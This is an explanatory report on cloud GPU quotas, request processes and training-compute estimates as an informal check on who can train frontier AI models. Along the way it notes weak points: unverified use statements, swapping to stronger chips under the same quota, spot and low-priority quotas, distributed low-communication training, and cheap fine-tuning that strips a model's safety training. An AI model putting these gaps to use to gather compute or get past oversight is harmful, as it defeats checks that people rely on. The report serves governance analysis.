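# GPU quotas and reserved capacity as an informal check on who can train large AI models

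## What GPU quotas are and why they matter for AI oversight

A GPU quota limits how many graphics processing units (GPUs) a customer can rent from a cloud company at one time. GPUs are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training artificial intelligence, and cloud companies rent out the computers in their data centers over the internet. Providers set quotas for commercial reasons, to manage fraud, unpaid bills and scarce machines. But an account that cannot rent many GPUs cannot train a large AI model on them, so quotas also serve as an informal check on who can train one.

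A new customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud companies, cannot by default rent a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, even with a valid payment card. AWS counts quota in virtual processors, or vCPUs, and this machine has 192, according to Jamison (2026), in *AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant*, a guide on AWS's site for startups. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for AWS's European cloud, lists default quotas of five vCPUs in total for ordinary machines and zero for GPU machines. A customer who tried to start an older and much smaller GPU machine posted the resulting error on AWS's user forum, in *Cloudformation for AMI with GPU fails with vCPU limit of 0?*: "You have requested more vCPU capacity than your current vCPU limit of 0 allows". Someone replied that new accounts start with no quota for that family of machines.

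Price does not stop this customer from renting eight H100s. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual rentals from specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour (one GPU rented for one hour) in mid-October 2026. At that rate, eight H100s cost about $22 an hour, which almost any payment card would cover.

### How cloud renting works

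The H100 is a data-center chip that Nvidia sells for AI work. Here, "H100-class GPU" means an H100 or a data-center AI chip of similar or greater power, such as Nvidia's H200 and B200. Customers rent an "instance", which is a whole computer or a share of one that stays in the provider's building and that they control over the internet. AWS offers a small instance with one H100 and a large one with eight. For a big training job, a customer rents many large instances and connects them by a fast network into a cluster that works on one model.

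Providers divide their data centers into regions and their regions into zones, and most quotas apply to a single region or zone. AWS sets them per account and per region. CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a newer cloud company that mainly rents GPUs), sets them per organization, per type of machine and per zone. Google Cloud sets a quota for each GPU model in each region and also limits the total number of GPUs a new account can use across all models and regions, so new customers must stay within both limits.

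There are three main ways to rent:

- **On-demand.** The customer starts a machine when it suits and pays for the time it runs, with no commitment. AWS charges by the second, with a minimum of one minute.
- **Spot.** The customer takes machines that the provider has standing idle, at a discount that Jamison puts at up to 70 percent. The provider can take them back, so the work has to survive interruption.
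- **Reserved capacity.** The provider sets GPUs aside for one customer for a fixed period, and the customer commits to pay for them. Among the choices in AWS's *Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options* is the Capacity Block, which reserves a cluster of GPU machines.

Customers who are ready to commit money are mostly still subject to quotas. AWS has separate quotas for on-demand machines, spot machines and Capacity Blocks, and it counts ordinary capacity reservations against the on-demand quota even when they are unused. Google Cloud requires customers to have quota for the relevant GPUs before they can buy a long-term commitment to specific hardware. For its H200 and B200 machines, Google lists no standard quota, only one for committed use and one for machines it can take back. A new customer who wants those chips apparently has to accept either a commitment or the risk of interruption.

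### Permission, stock and money

A quota gives a customer permission to use GPUs, but the customer may still be unable to get them. The machines may all be in use, or the customer may be unable to pay or to convince the provider that it can.

Cloud providers distinguish between a customer's permission to use machines and the supply of machines. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance launch issues* lists a different error for each. A customer who has reached the quota gets "InstanceLimitExceeded" and can ask AWS for a higher limit. A customer who is within quota when AWS has run out of that machine gets "InsufficientInstanceCapacity" and can wait a few minutes, request fewer machines at a time or try another type. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* defines quota as permission to deploy a certain number of processors or machines and capacity as the computers actually available in a given place,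 and warns that a customer with ample quota may still get none. CoreWeave's system reports the two conditions separately for each group of machines. If a customer requests more machines than the quota allows, the system queues as many as fit and discards the rest of the request. The customer may still have to wait for the queued machines to become available.

During a shortage, customers who complain that they "can't get GPUs" may mean that they have reached their quota or that the provider has no machines available. The difference matters a good deal for oversight because only a quota involves any judgment about the customer, however crude. A quota applies to a particular account. When on-demand machines are out of stock, they are unavailable to everyone who asks at that moment, and the same customers may succeed next week.

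Renting GPUs involves both price and credit. The price is the same for new and old customers, at least for small on-demand rentals. Credit is the provider's confidence that it will collect, and it affects how much a customer is permitted to rent. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* describes a quota as "a credit limit, not a capacity guarantee". The comparison is apt because, without a quota, a customer with a valid card could start a thousand eight-GPU machines and run up a bill of more than $500,000 a day at October's price. The card's ability to cover a $22 charge is little evidence that the customer could pay that bill.

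Customers can sometimes resolve a provider's concerns about their credit by paying in advance. Google Cloud may ask for advance payment when a customer requests a higher quota, and it credits the payment against later charges. Price, credit and quota are still separate constraints. A new customer who can afford a cluster may have no quota, and a long-standing customer may be unable to afford even a week's use of a generous quota.

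### The reasons providers give for quotas

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, the three largest general cloud companies (known as "hyperscalers"), all explain their quotas in public documentation, and their reasons partly overlap.

AWS justifies quotas first as a protection for customers. It tells new customers that quotas help them build up activity gradually and reduce the risk of a large bill from an unexpected spike in use. In its guidance for engineers, *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints*, AWS calls quotas "operational guardrails" against accidentally starting more machines than needed. It adds that they limit the rate of automated requests to protect its services from abuse.

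Microsoft says quotas protect customers from badly sized deployments and mistaken use, and protect Azure from "deceptive or inappropriate consumption" and unexpected demand. According to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Foundry*, the purpose is to prevent budget overruns due to fraud and to respect Azure's capacity limits. Google Cloud mainly cites the benefits to other customers, saying that quotas keep access fair, reduce sudden spikes in use and stop one user from overloading a shared service.

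Customers of Oracle, a smaller rival, agree on their limits with a sales representative when they buy the service, according to Oracle's *Service Limits*. Those who sign up without a representative get default or trial limits, which Oracle may later raise automatically based on their usage and account standing.

None of these companies describes its quotas as an AI safety measure. The reasons they give are surprise bills, fraud, overload, fairness and scarce stock, none of which concerns what a customer's model might be able to do. AWS's advice mentions "abuse", but this refers to a flood of automated requests. Microsoft's phrase "deceptive or inappropriate consumption" is broader and could be stretched to cover a customer who lies about the purpose of a training run, but Microsoft doesn't say this, and its other explanation points to fraud. Google does not disclose the criteria its automated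 systems use to judge requests for more quota, so that customers cannot game them. Those criteria could include dangerous uses, though nothing in Google's stated reasons suggests that they do.

A GPU quota keeps strangers away from large numbers of GPUs today, whatever the provider's motive for setting it. But the motive is a fair guide to when the provider will relax it. A provider that sets a quota because it fears an unpaid bill has little reason to keep it once the customer has paid in advance. The same is true when the quota was set because GPUs were scarce and some now sit idle.

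### Why quotas bear on AI oversight

People who want some outside control over the most powerful AI systems pay attention to computing power because training these systems takes so much of it. A developer can write the software and copy the data without anyone noticing, but training requires thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and those chips often belong to a cloud company. Oracle's *GPU Instances* advertises clusters of up to 16,384 H100s, or 131,072 of the newer B200s. These are the largest sizes offered and don't show that anyone has rented one, but other evidence suggests that AI developers regularly rent from cloud companies. AWS's page for H100 machines includes a testimonial from Tom Brown, a cofounder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes AI startups that seem to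 have committed to more rented servers than they can use. When a developer rents chips, another company has to agree before training can start, so some people want to make cloud providers a formal checkpoint, although quotas don't limit developers that own their data centers.

A customer needs much more than a payment card to rent a serious training cluster. On AWS, 16,384 H100s in eight-GPU machines would require a quota of 393,216 vCPUs, and the default is zero. At October's price, they would cost about $1.1 million a day. Here, "rationing" means the combination of quotas, reviews, contracts and price that a customer faces. The question is whether rationing would stop an unknown customer, one with no record at the provider and no one to vouch for them, from frontier-scale training, meaning training that uses about as much computation as the largest current models.

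GPU rationing stops some customers and lets others through, whether or not anyone designed it as a screen. Judging it as one means asking whom it stops, whom it lets through, and whether it still stops them when the seller needs customers.

GPU quotas block some people who pose no danger. In *New startups can't acquire cloud resources*, Shank describes opening an AWS account for a new company and finding almost everything beyond a basic web server closed to it. Weeks of correspondence followed, with promises that the company could pay. Google Cloud was no different. Shank attributes this to new accounts having no payment history, which leads providers to assume that the owner cannot afford expensive machines or does not need them yet. Turning away honest founders is a drawback of quotas, but it does not show that they fail as a check. To be useful for oversight, quotas must prevent an unknown,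 well-funded customer from getting as many GPUs as a frontier-scale training run requires.

In Shank's case, AWS set quotas according to each account's history rather than who held it. Shank also has an AWS account dating from 2009, with a long record of paid bills, and its quotas are higher than Shank expects ever to need. A good history is evidence that a customer pays, but it is weak evidence about what they intend to train. This is one customer's experience, and Shank doesn't say how many GPUs the old account could rent, so we can't conclude that such an account could get thousands of them.

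The last test is how much it costs the seller to refuse a customer. At October's price, a provider with idle machines gives up about $526 a day for every eight-GPU machine it declines to rent, while a provider with a queue of buyers loses nothing because someone else will take the machine. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply after years in which the industry assumed demand was endless. The startups with spare servers now also sell capacity through brokers, and they do not have to apply the quotas of the cloud company they rent from.

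## Estimating how many GPUs a frontier-scale training run needs

A frontier-scale training run needs tens of thousands of H100s for about three months. Anyone judging a GPU quota can repeat the short calculation behind this estimate for a different chip or a longer schedule.

The estimate starts with the amount of arithmetic in the run, measured in FLOP (individual additions or multiplications). For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

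The number of GPUs then follows from their speed and the time available:

> GPUs needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds)

Peak FLOP per second is the chip's maximum speed, according to its maker. Utilization is the share of that peak that goes into training. It is always well below 100 percent because chips sit idle while waiting for data, other chips or repairs. A well-run large cluster might reach 40 percent.

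A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40 percent utilization. An H100 peaks at about 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second with 16-bit numbers, so at that utilization it does about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour. Nvidia also advertises a peak twice as high, but it applies only when half the numbers are zero, in a certain pattern, which is rarely true in training. Finishing the run in 90 days, or 2,160 hours, requires about 32,500 H100s. Renting them for that time would cost about $190 million at October's price and, on AWS, require a quota of 780,000 vCPUs.

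Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Assumptions for a run of 10^26 FLOP | GPUs needed |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers, 40 percent utilization, 90 days | 32,500 |
| Same, at 30 percent utilization | 43,300 |
| Same, at 50 percent utilization | 26,000 |
| Same, in 30 days | 97,500 |
| Same, in 180 days | 16,300 |
| Same, in 270 days | 10,800 |
| Same, with 8-bit numbers | 16,200 |
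| Grace Blackwell GPU, 16-bit numbers, 90 days | 12,900 |
| Grace Blackwell GPU, 8-bit numbers, 180 days | 3,200 |

A customer can't extend a training run indefinitely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who started earlier.

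A chip can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the number format affects how many GPUs a run needs. The saving is usually smaller than the table suggests because some steps still need the longer format. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the improvement from lower-precision formats over ten years at eightfold.

Grace Blackwell is a newer Nvidia system whose GPUs each peak at about 2,500 teraFLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. A customer who rents these chips, trains with 8-bit numbers and accepts a longer training run needs about a tenth as many GPUs as in the worked example. A limit on the number of GPUs therefore gets weaker as chips improve, unless the provider lowers it.

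### How the largest current runs compare

The largest runs are now about ten times the size of the worked example. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates that OpenAI used almost 10^27 FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, from 2023. These are estimates because the big AI companies don't publish their training details.

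OpenAI's statements about its hardware fit the estimate. The company trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, and there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next. By the formula, 100,000 of these chips at 40 percent utilization would do 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days.

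The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

But a developer doesn't need the largest run to make a leading model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) adds that the figure includes training after the main run, and worries that this undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement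 covers only "most" models. Even so, an unknown customer with 32,500 H100s for 90 days would have about as much computation as Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models, though not Anthropic's methods.

### Training thresholds in law

Some laws use the size of a training run to decide which developers have extra duties. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes the main ones:

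- **European Union.** Under the AI Act, general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP must undergo safety evaluations and adversarial testing. By the formula, that is about 3,250 H100s for 90 days.
- **California.** SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million.
- **United States.** Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It was in force from October 2023 to January 2025.

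These duties fall on the developer and don't limit how many GPUs a cloud company may rent to a customer. A customer can cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a tenth of the cluster in the worked example, and companies well outside the few AI giants have already crossed it. Epoch AI listed 33 models above that threshold in 2025, including one from the oil company Aramco and two from the French startup Mistral.

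Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a model's training compute exceeds a given threshold. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. A cloud provider has better evidence because it knows how many GPUs a customer rented and for how long.

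### What a smaller cluster can train

The formula can also be used to estimate a rough ceiling on the size of a training run from the size of the cluster. One H100 at 40 percent utilization does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, and multiplying that by the number of GPUs gives the ceiling for a run of that length. The table below uses estimates from Bhatia for GPT-2 and Astra, from Epoch AI for GPT-4, and from Rahman for DeepSeek-V3.

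| H100s for 90 days | Total FLOP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10^22 | Five times GPT-2 (2019) |
| 64 | 2 × 10^23 | About two-thirds of GPT-3 (2020) |
| 1,070 | 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
| 6,800 | 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 16,384 | 5 × 10^25 | Half the worked example |
| 325,000 | 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |

Oracle's largest advertised H100 cluster has 16,384 GPUs. A customer who rented all of it would need about six months to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 1,000 years on a single eight-GPU machine.

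Comparisons with old models make small clusters look weaker than they are, because developers have learned to get more from the same computation. The startup Magic reported in September 2026 that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation (*>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, 2026). The run used about half as much computation as GPT-3 and cost about $500,000. By the formula, about 50 H100s could do that much arithmetic in 90 days. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, and it beat every open base model Magic tested.

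Magic's tests measured how well each model predicted code, research papers and mathematical reasoning that it had not seen in training. This is a good measure of the first stage of training, but the model needs further training before it can work as an assistant or agent. An unknown customer using published methods instead of Magic's recipe would also get a weaker model from the same $500,000 and 50 GPUs.

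Still, a quota of 64 GPUs limits the size of a training run much more than the ability of the resulting model. It holds a customer to about one five-hundredth the size of the worked example, but a skilled team could use those GPUs to match a base model that leading developers used far more computation to train. Epoch AI also notes that Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator from 2024, used less than 10^23 FLOP. A customer with 64 H100s could do that much computation in about six weeks.

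### Why the GPUs need a fast network

These figures assume that the GPUs sit in one cluster with fast connections. During training, groups of GPUs process different batches of text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. Ordinarily, they average their adjustments before any group starts its next batch, and they repeat this many thousands of times.

For a model with 400 billion parameters, one set of parameter adjustments at two bytes each is 800 gigabytes. A single data-center link of 400 gigabits per second can carry that in 16 seconds, and a real cluster spreads the load over many links. A 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take almost 18 hours. The model is also too big for the memory of one eight-H100 machine, so machines must exchange intermediate results within every step.

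A slow network lowers utilization because GPUs do no arithmetic while they wait for it. If utilization fell from 40 percent to 4 percent, 32,500 scattered H100s would do as much work as 3,250 in a cluster with a fast network.

The best-known way to reduce this penalty is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites combine their copies only occasionally. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites work that cut communication by a factor of up to 500 for models of up to 10 billion parameters.

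A newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, copes better with sites that run at different speeds or fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), it ran about as fast across separate sites as in one place, while ordinary training across the sites was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was somewhat contrived, because they gave both methods only the minimum network capacity and a serious project would arrange more in advance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test in which the same method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the model was as good as one trained in a single data center.

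On slower connections, developers have to trade speed against quality. In one set of tests in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), GPUs spent 36 percent of their time computing when the sites combined their work every 100 steps, and 85 percent when the sites combined it every 1,000 steps. But the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 19 to 28.

What happens at frontier scale is less certain. Rahman estimates that splitting a run across more small sites increases losses, so that hardware costs rise steeply on the way to 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the assumption that frontier training needs large, identifiable clusters as "increasingly fragile", but cites research that found it unclear how far low-communication methods can keep up with the frontier.

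Leading developers already spread some training runs, including those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, over several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Yet OpenAI put Astra's 100,000 GPUs at one site, which suggests that a single site still has advantages for a company that can get one. Small allotments in several places are more useful to an unknown customer than they were a few years ago, but probably much less useful than the same number of GPUs in one cluster.

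### Harmful uses that need far fewer GPUs

Some dangerous uses of AI need too little computation to be caught by any limit aimed at large clusters. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new examples. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and fine-tuning can remove the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 30 H100-hours, which cost about $80 at October's price.

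Other harmful uses involve no training. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Renting eight H100s for $1,000 would provide less than two days of use.

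Specialized biological models are also small by frontier standards. Epoch AI found none above 10^25 FLOP in its 2025 search. The 10^23 FLOP threshold in the revoked US order corresponds to about 33 H100s running for 90 days, so a provider that scrutinized only customers who wanted thousands of GPUs would miss a run of that size.

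## Checking what a new account can rent and how it asks for more

An unknown customer initially can't rent any H100s from AWS or Azure, and usually can't from Google Cloud. Some neoclouds allow a few dozen. To rent more, the customer has to ask, and approval depends largely on how long the account has existed, how much it has used and whether it has paid its bills. Customers often have to explain what the GPUs are for, at least for large requests, but no provider discussed here describes checking whether the explanation is true.

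### Default quotas at the hyperscalers

AWS's default of zero covers the entire P, G and Trn families of machines. The P family includes the H100 machines, the G family has smaller GPUs, and the Trn family has AWS's own training chips. A new customer therefore can't get around the limit by choosing different hardware.

AWS warns that a new or little-used account may have a lower quota than the published default. This makes no difference for P machines, whose default is already zero, but it does mean that the published figures aren't guaranteed. In *New account stuck at 0 TPM/RPM for all Bedrock models* (2026), a customer of Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models over the internet, reports having a quota of zero for a model whose published default was 5 million tokens a minute. AWS closed the customer's five support cases with the same advice, to build up at least one billing cycle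 of steady use and ask again. The "applied quota value" in an account's console is therefore a better guide to its quota than the documentation.

Google Cloud counts GPUs rather than vCPUs, and a new customer can run only as many as the lower of its regional and global limits allows. The global limit, GPUS_ALL_REGIONS, applies to a project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's work. A project with a regional quota of 64 H100s and a global quota of eight can run only eight.

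These limits are easy to confuse. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* lists one H100 quota for A3 Mega machines and another for A3 High and A3 Edge machines, so a customer can have plenty of H100 quota for the wrong machine. When a request to start a machine fails, the error usually shows which layer's limit was too low. But Google Cloud's *GPU quota errors*, which covers one type of H100 machine, says the regional error may give only a generic name that doesn't match the quota the customer has to raise. Google publishes the names of these quotas but not their default values. Users who posted about their own projects reported global limits of zero or one.

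Azure also has two layers of limits, but both apply within a region. Microsoft sets one limit for each family of machines and another for all the customer's vCPUs in the region, and a new machine has to fit within both. The limits apply to each subscription, Azure's unit for billing. When Microsoft approves a larger quota for a family, it automatically raises the regional total, so the customer doesn't have to make the second request that Google requires.

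Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*, in the edition for Azure's Chinese cloud, lists a default quota of zero cores for GPU machines. An older global edition lists the same default. Azure Machine Learning is a managed service for training and running models, and most of its quota is separate from the quota for ordinary Azure machines. A customer can open any number of subscriptions, but each one starts with zero GPU cores and needs its own request for more.

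Azure's zero default may have a gap. Microsoft allows 100 to 3,000 cores per region from the start for low-priority machines, which Azure can take back. This single limit covers all families of machines, and Microsoft doesn't say whether a new customer can use those cores on GPU machines. Anyone relying on the zero default should test this on a new subscription.

Azure Machine Learning also limits the size of a single job. A cluster with the fast connections that large training runs need can have at most 100 machines, and a job ends after 21 days, unless Microsoft grants an exception. With eight H100s in each machine, one job could use 800 GPUs and perform about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, or 0.6 percent of the worked example. A customer could save the partly trained model and continue it in a new job, or rent ordinary Azure machines instead, so these limits make a larger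 training run less convenient but don't prevent it.

### Default quotas at two neoclouds

Neoclouds can be more generous. Parasail gives every user a quota of four GPUs of any type, according to its *Quota Management*. It raises this to eight without asking for a reason, but customers who want more have to explain in detail what the GPUs are for. Parasail's examples involve running existing models, such as DeepSeek V3, so its quota is better evidence of how a small provider treats new customers than of what they could train there.

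Nebius, a larger neocloud, lets new customers start with much more. Nebius' *Quotas in Compute* lists a default of 32 H100s and 32 H200s in one European region, and a default of zero everywhere for the newer B200 and B300. Thirty-two H100s are far too few for frontier-scale training, since they would need more than 200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But in 90 days they could roughly reach the revoked US order's threshold for biological models. That would cost about $190,000 at October's price, and the customer might not need a higher quota.

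Nebius also allows 128 spot machines per region, which it calls "preemptible". Its GPU limits apply only to regular machines, so the published quotas would let a new customer start 128 preemptible machines with eight GPUs each. That is 1,024 GPUs, nearly enough to match DeepSeek-V3's training run in 90 days. This seems very unlikely to work in practice. Nebius would need that many idle machines, and the bill could reach $67,000 a day at October's price, before any spot discount. Letting a customer run up such a bill on a new payment card would be a large risk, so Nebius probably has some check other than the published quota.

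These figures may already be out of date. Nebius now has two quota tiers, "default" and "full", and automatically moves customers between them based on their usage history, at times it chooses and without telling them. Reserved GPUs don't count toward these limits. By contrast, AWS Fundamentals, a third-party guide, lists AWS's default quota for one type of reserved H200 block as zero.

| Provider | Default quota | What it counts | Where it applies |
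|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0 | vCPUs in P machines | Each account, in each region |
| Google Cloud | 0 or 1, according to users | GPUs of all types | New projects, across all regions |
| Microsoft (Azure Machine Learning) | 0 | Cores in GPU machines | Each subscription, in each region |
| Nebius | 32 H100s and 32 H200s | GPUs in regular machines | One European region |
| Parasail | 4 | GPUs of any type | Each user |

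### Converting a quota into GPUs

Google's and Nebius' quotas count GPUs, but AWS quotas count vCPUs and have to be converted. An AWS machine with eight H100s has 192 vCPUs, or 24 per GPU, so dividing a P quota by 24 gives the number of H100s it allows in large machines. A quota of 1,536 vCPUs allows 64. The worked example's 780,000 vCPUs would cover about 4,063 machines, and the customer would need the whole quota in one region to form one cluster.

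AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* recommends asking for 10 to 30 percent more than the planned use. A customer who followed this advice for the worked example would request between 860,000 and a million vCPUs.

The vCPU quota needed for a given number of GPUs depends on the machine. AWS's single-H100 machine uses 16 vCPUs, so 32,500 of these machines would need a quota of only 520,000 vCPUs. But they would make a much worse cluster, because all data passing between GPUs would have to travel between machines.

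Newer chips matter more for oversight because they let a customer do more computing under the same quota. Machines with eight B200s and machines with eight H100s each use 192 vCPUs of the same P quota, but a B200 does more than twice as much arithmetic per second. A customer with enough quota for 64 H100s can therefore switch to 64 B200s and more than double the size of its training run without asking AWS for an increase. A record that lists the customer's limit as "64 H100s" would then understate it by more than half.

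### How a customer asks for more

To request a quota increase on AWS, a customer chooses a region and a quota, enters a new value and clicks "Request", according to the edition of *Amazon EC2 service quotas* for AWS's Chinese regions. None of these steps includes a question about the purpose. If the request goes to AWS's support staff, the customer gets a case number and can explain further in the support case. Each region needs a separate request.

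Customers who know what to include in a quota request have an advantage. AWS advises customers to name the machine types in their use-case description and to specify whether the machines will run at the same time. In its guide for startups, AWS warns that companies without help from one of its solutions architects (engineers who advise customers) spend hours looking up quota codes, miscount vCPUs and submit requests that fail.

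AWS mostly looks for an explanation of why the customer needs the machine. In *Quota increase appeal*, Rebelo asked AWS to reconsider after it refused a machine for an amateur learning 3D modeling. An expert on AWS's forum advised describing the specific work, why it needed that machine, and how long and how often the machine would run. The expert didn't ask for documents to support these answers. The expert added that AWS would usually respond within 24 to 48 hours, though settling the request could take a couple of days.

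On Google Cloud, a customer who wants H100s files two requests, one for the regional limit and one for the global limit. Google Cloud's page *GPU quota* gives the steps for one type of H100 machine. The customer finds each limit in a list, enters the number of GPUs and submits the request. If Google approves, it emails the customer, and the new quota should appear within about 15 minutes. If Google refuses, its email may explain what to do next.

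Azure customers can request a higher quota by entering a new limit or moving a slider to a higher percentage. Microsoft usually answers within minutes. If it refuses, the customer can open a support request and make their case to an engineer. GPU customers may have to start with a support request. SkyPilot's *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide for users of a tool that runs AI jobs on several clouds, notes that most GPU machines on Azure still require one. Customers on a free trial can't get an increase until they upgrade to a paid subscription. Oracle's request form has a field for the customer's reason for wanting an increase.

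Microsoft asks for far more detail in one case, when customers need to run more copies of a model on Azure Machine Learning. They have to give the expected traffic, the type and number of machines, any benchmark results and a schedule, and confirm that their budget covers the cost. Microsoft also asks them to describe the "scenario and workload", with text and images as examples, which is the closest it comes to asking what the model does. These questions are sensible for checking whether a customer has planned properly and can pay.

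### Who decides

AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* says that AWS often approves smaller quota increases automatically, while its support staff may have to process larger ones by hand. It gives no figure for what counts as smaller. AWS can also approve part of a request, so a customer who asks for eight machines might get two.

AWS's software and support engineers apply different standards to quota requests. One AWS feature automatically requests an increase as a customer nears a limit. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, the software applies preset criteria to these requests, which may be stricter than the standards for requests that go through support, and gives no reason when it refuses. An engineer can consider other circumstances and may approve a request that the software has just rejected, so a persuasive customer has a reason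 to try to reach one.

Google Cloud also leaves most decisions to automated systems. It discloses only two of their criteria, resource availability and how long the customer has used Google Cloud. Some requests go on to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider a customer's "unique circumstances". Google's *How to request more project quota* adds that the company looks at what most legitimate customers use, the customer's own history and any earlier penalties for abuse. A new account has no earlier penalties, so this last check works only against known offenders who return under the same name.

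One of Google's criteria is whether the region has enough GPUs. If H100s are scarce there, Google may refuse a request that it would have approved from the same account a month earlier. Google doesn't have to say which criterion a request failed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal reflects doubts about the customer or a shortage of machines.

A customer can also get a higher quota without requesting it. Google Cloud's quota adjuster, which customers can switch on, tries to raise a quota by about 10 to 20 percent when use gets close to the limit. This suits a business that grows steadily, but reaching a frontier-scale cluster this way would be slow. A customer who started with eight GPUs and got 20 percent more each time would need 46 increases to reach 32,500, and would have to use nearly the whole quota before each one. Percentage increases would not help a customer whose quota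 is zero.

Customers who fail the automated check often end up with a sales team, which may not want them. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend, an independent contractor, describes asking Google for a single GPU of any type to demonstrate that a project worked. Google's sales staff replied that they couldn't help because the project was personal and didn't belong to an organization. An individual developer in Australia got the same answer about another quota, according to *Urgent Help Needed*. This rule shuts out hobbyists, but a well-funded stranger can register a company.

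### Whether anyone verifies the stated use

None of these providers' quota documentation describes anyone verifying the stated use, before or after the provider approves a request. The documentation covers the account's history, the supply of machines and, for larger requests, the customer's own explanation. SkyPilot advises customers to answer any emails asking how they will use the GPUs, since this improves their chances. This is a check in that someone reads the answer, but the customer writes it, and guides such as the unofficial *Support escalation guide* for Azure list what a good request contains, including technical evidence and a statement of business impact.

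AWS recommends naming particular machine types in a quota request, but says the customer can switch to others in the same family after approval. In its example, a customer who got enough quota for two older machines runs one eight-B200 machine instead. AWS approves a number of vCPUs, and nothing in the process ties them to the project the customer described.

Providers monitor how much of a quota a customer uses, and Google's adjuster depends on this. Nebius may cut a quota that a customer has left mostly unused for a long time, though never below the default. It first emails the customer and allows a grace period, usually two days. Monitoring usage would expose a customer who collected quota in advance and left it idle, but not one who asked for GPUs to study proteins and trained a language model on them, because the GPUs would be used just as heavily.

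Checking a customer's identity is separate from checking how they will use GPUs, and it doesn't necessarily help them get any. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* describes how a student with a paid account asked Google in 2025 for one T4, a small and old GPU, for a college project. Google's system refused and referred the student to Sales. The next day, Google asked for government identification and confirmed the account within minutes, but the quota page still showed the same refusal. After nearly three days, the billing team answered the support case by referring the student to Sales again. Since Google had already confirmed who the student was, the obstacle was apparently something else, such as the account's history or a lack of available GPUs.

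Providers may well run more checks than they publish. A reviewer could look up the company, ask for a call or notice that a two-person startup has requested 1,000 GPUs. An oversight body that wants to rely on such checks would need the provider to confirm that they happen and to report how often they lead to a refusal.

### How account history affects the answer

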